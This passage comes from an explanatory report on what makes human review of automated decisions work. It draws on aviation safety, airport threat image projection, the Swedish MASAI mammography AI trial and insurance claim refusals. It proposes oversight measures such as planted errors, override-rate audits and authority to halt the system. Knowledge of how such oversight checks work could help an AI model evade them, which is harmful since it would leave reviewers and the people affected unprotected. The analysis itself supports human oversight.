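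In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for American aviation. A pilot who reports an unintentional mistake within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and NASA removes the names before it shares the report. An insurance clerk who admits approving files without reading them has no such protection, so the insurer is unlikely to hear about it.

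Airlines also changed how crews check each other. In December 1978 the captain of a United DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, preoccupied with a landing-gear problem, until the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The other crew members had noticed the fuel running low but had not pressed the captain hard enough about it. Crew resource management, which United began teaching in 1981 and US regulators later made compulsory, trains junior crew members to speak up and captains to listen. In 2001 Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of this training. They found that it generally improved crews' knowledge and behaviour, but they could not establish its effect on safety, partly because accidents are so rare.

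Certification rules also cover the design of the cockpit. Since 2010, for example, the FAA has required new designs to rank alerts by urgency, so that a crew facing several at once can tell which to handle first. Boeing's 737 MAX did not have to meet all of this rule because it was an update of an older aircraft.

The MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so the pilots were the safeguard if that sensor was wrong. Boeing assumed they would react within about four seconds, but a US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement.

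In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The captain countered it more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed. The previous day, a different crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor that MCAS controlled and landed safely. Their report left out important details, and the aircraft went back into service.

By the time an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, Boeing had told pilots about the switches. The Ethiopian crew used them, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The two crashes killed 346 people.

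Pilots are well trained, they share their passengers' danger, and a regulator must approve every aircraft design. These safeguards were not enough when Boeing withheld information and the FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's own employees. Before the MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, and the FAA required pilots to practise in a simulator.

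### False threats at the airport

An airport screener may never see a real bomb at work, so nobody can tell from an ordinary shift whether they would spot one. Threat image projection (TIP) gives screeners something to find by adding false threats to X-ray images of real bags. Schwaninger and Wales note that the idea predates airport screening, citing a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and factory inspectors. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported the FAA's plan to bring TIP to American checkpoints.

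In the largest published test, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software projected a gun, knife, bomb or other item from a library of about 1,000 images onto roughly one bag in 34. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button and learned at once whether it was false. If it was, the screener examined the bag again without the projected item; otherwise, staff inspected the bag further.

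The airport also covertly sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners found the item in 79 per cent of 1,184 tests, and those with higher TIP scores did better. Screeners who scored one standard deviation above average had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of finding the item, which would mean a detection rate of about 85 per cent instead of 79.

TIP scores somewhat overstate how well screeners detect real threats, because the false ones are easier to find. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) studied an airport where screeners detected 88 per cent of the false threats. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged about a third to be flawed or unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 per cent of images with loose items in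 a tray, but only 8 per cent of those with bags.

Buser and colleagues tested whether TIP measures how well screeners detect threats, not whether it makes them better at it. Scores at the airport they studied rose over the four years, but the screeners may have learned to recognise the images. The system also didn't record how often each screener stopped a harmless bag, so some may have scored well by suspecting more bags.

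Scoring a screener fairly takes many false threats. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 per screener before 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, and more once scores approached 90 per cent. Seventy per cent is enough for comparing groups, but they recommend at least 80 per cent for decisions about individuals, which took an average of 214 false threats. Individual scores need to be reliable because, under EU rules, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to the X-ray machine.

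The EU also limits continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* says little is known about how performance changes over time. The Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when screeners were busy.

A testing programme helps only if someone uses the results. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that airports' threat image projection (TIP) data had been incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American checkpoints, had not analysed the data nationally. When it did, it concluded that TIP helped to keep screeners vigilant but was a poor guide to what training they needed.

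The TSA's covert tests showed more serious problems. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that undercover agents got mock explosives or banned weapons through in 67 of 70 attempts. In one test, a pat-down missed a fake bomb taped to an agent's back. These agents knew the procedures and tested the whole checkpoint, so their results aren't comparable with the European airport's 79 per cent. The TSA was also slow to respond to such findings. In 2019 the GAO reported that the TSA had sometimes taken up to seven months just to assign an office to start fixing a weakness.

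### One radiologist or two

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray) in European screening programmes. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could help decide which mammograms needed a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readings.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a procedure in which an AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For examinations that scored 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists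 looked at only after their own reading. They were to recall women in the top 1 per cent of risk for further tests unless the AI was obviously wrong.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the readings and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added the final results. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years.

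| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists did 44 per cent less reading and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* emphasised the 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, but that difference could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20 per cent more, so the trial still met its main goal. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women, although there was no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers,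 which are the most likely to be harmless.

The hospital saved time without making human review a formality, because it cut most of the second readings and kept the first. When the software failed to analyse an examination, which happened 342 times, the woman got the usual two readings.

MASAI tested the procedure as a whole. It had no group screened by AI alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added. It also can't show whether looking at the images before seeing the AI's marks made a difference, since all the radiologists did so. Answering before seeing the AI's answer didn't help the physicians who classified heart sounds. All the reading in MASAI took place at one Swedish unit, with one version of one company's software.

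Other trials divided the work differently. In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI was an independent reader whose result the radiologists could not see, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI, or the AI alone, found about as many cancers as two radiologists. But examinations that the AI flagged still went to a conference of radiologists. The review advises against averaging these trials with MASAI because they addressed different questions. Many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in screening, according to Lund University.

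### Measures for reviewing AI

An insurer whose clerks review refusals could adapt five measures from these fields. The evidence for them varies:

| Measure | Evidence from these fields | Evidence from reviewing AI decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Airport scores predict success in covert tests | Anthropic's experiment with coding agents |
| Minimum time per case | None; the EU limits the length of a session | Proposed only |
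| Independent evidence | Part of the procedure that MASAI tested | Allegheny County staff often noticed wrong scores |
| Override and reversal rates | Screening programmes count missed cancers | Proposed only as a test of reviewers |
| Authority to stop the system | Long used in plants and cockpits, without controlled trials | Proposed, and required by Article 14 of the EU AI Act |

Planting errors is the best-supported way to measure how well reviewers detect them. The insurer could add refusals it knows are wrong to the queue and tell the clerk straight after each decision whether that case was planted. This would reduce the loss of trust that Bainbridge feared from deliberate failures. If a clerk handles 100 files a day and 3 per cent are planted, it takes about seven working weeks to collect 100 planted cases. The regulator's test described earlier used only 20, which is too few to rank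 clerks fairly. The insurer should also count how many correct refusals the clerk rejects, which the airport could not do for harmless bags.

None of the studies described here tested a minimum time per case. MASAI reduced the number of readings and set no minimum time for each. An insurer could find its own minimum by planting errors in files, giving clerks different amounts of time to check them, and seeing when extra time stops helping. Applying the same minimum to every file might still waste effort on easy ones. In workshops on checking AI grading, Faas and colleagues found that people preferred to concentrate on borderline answers and the AI's known weaknesses.

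Independent evidence comes from a source that the software's conclusion cannot distort. A radiologist, for example, has the mammogram itself. The operators at Three Mile Island had a light that showed the command sent to a valve, not the valve's actual position, and a clerk who sees only "cover lapsed" has much the same problem. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) recommend that reviewers of high-stakes decisions justify them in their own words, and that someone verify high-risk actions through a separate channel. They don't test either idea on working reviewers, and a clerk in a hurry could paste the same justification into every file.

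An override rate becomes useful when the insurer also estimates how many errors its clerks miss, as a screening programme does when it counts interval cancers. Suppose clerks review 10,000 refusals and override 150, and a second team finds that 100 of those overrides were right. The team also re-examines a random sample of 400 of the 9,850 refusals the clerks approved, without seeing the software's reasons, and finds 8 wrong. This suggests that the clerks missed about 197 errors and caught 100 out of roughly 297, or about a third. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half. Reversals on appeal also reveal missed errors, without any extra review, but they cover only the patients who object.

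Reviewers should be able to stop more than a single case. A clerk who notices the software misreading a new form should be able to halt every refusal based on that form until somebody has checked it. Managers can test this with drills, as nuclear plants test their emergency plans several times a year. Gaube and colleagues add that oversight doesn't happen on its own, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them. Operators at Three Mile Island cut off the emergency water, which shows why people who can stop a system also need training and good information.

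### What the working cases had in common

Four features might explain why human control worked better in these fields than at Cigna:

| | When people learn of a missed error | Visible harm | Outside inspector | Trained staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | At once in a simulator, rarely in operation | Public, and costly to the owner | On site every day | Licensed and tested |
| Aviation | In simulators and through incident reports | Public, and shared by the pilots | Yes, but dependent on Boeing for the MAX | Licensed and tested |
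| Airport screening | Quickly for false threats, rarely for real ones | Public if an attack succeeds | Auditors and covert testers | Certified |
| Breast screening | Within about two years | Serious, but private | A cancer registry records the misses | Experienced radiologists |
| Cigna's PxDx | If a patient appeals | Mostly a bill | Courts and regulators, mainly after complaints | Doctors |

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is that in all four successful fields, somebody other than the reviewer finds out about errors that got through, by planting them, simulating them or tracing them afterwards. Nothing in the published documents suggests that Cigna did this for PxDx. Training doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures, because Cigna's reviewers were doctors. Feedback doesn't have to be fast, since breast screening programmes have to wait up to two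 years to learn about interval cancers.

These fields probably started looking at the problem because the harm was visible. Three Mile Island and the crashes of the 1970s made it hard for companies to go on as before, whereas 300,000 refused claims caused no single visible event.

This comparison rests on only seven cases (the four fields, Cigna, the Dutch benefits affair and Robodebt), while four features that can each be present or absent make 16 combinations. The cases can't show which feature mattered most, or whether all four are needed. The evidence also varies in quality, from a randomised trial in breast screening to one airport's records and, for nuclear power, the absence of another meltdown. All four fields guard against death or serious illness and are known for taking human error seriously. A field with the same features whose reviewers miss most errors would probably go unnoticed.
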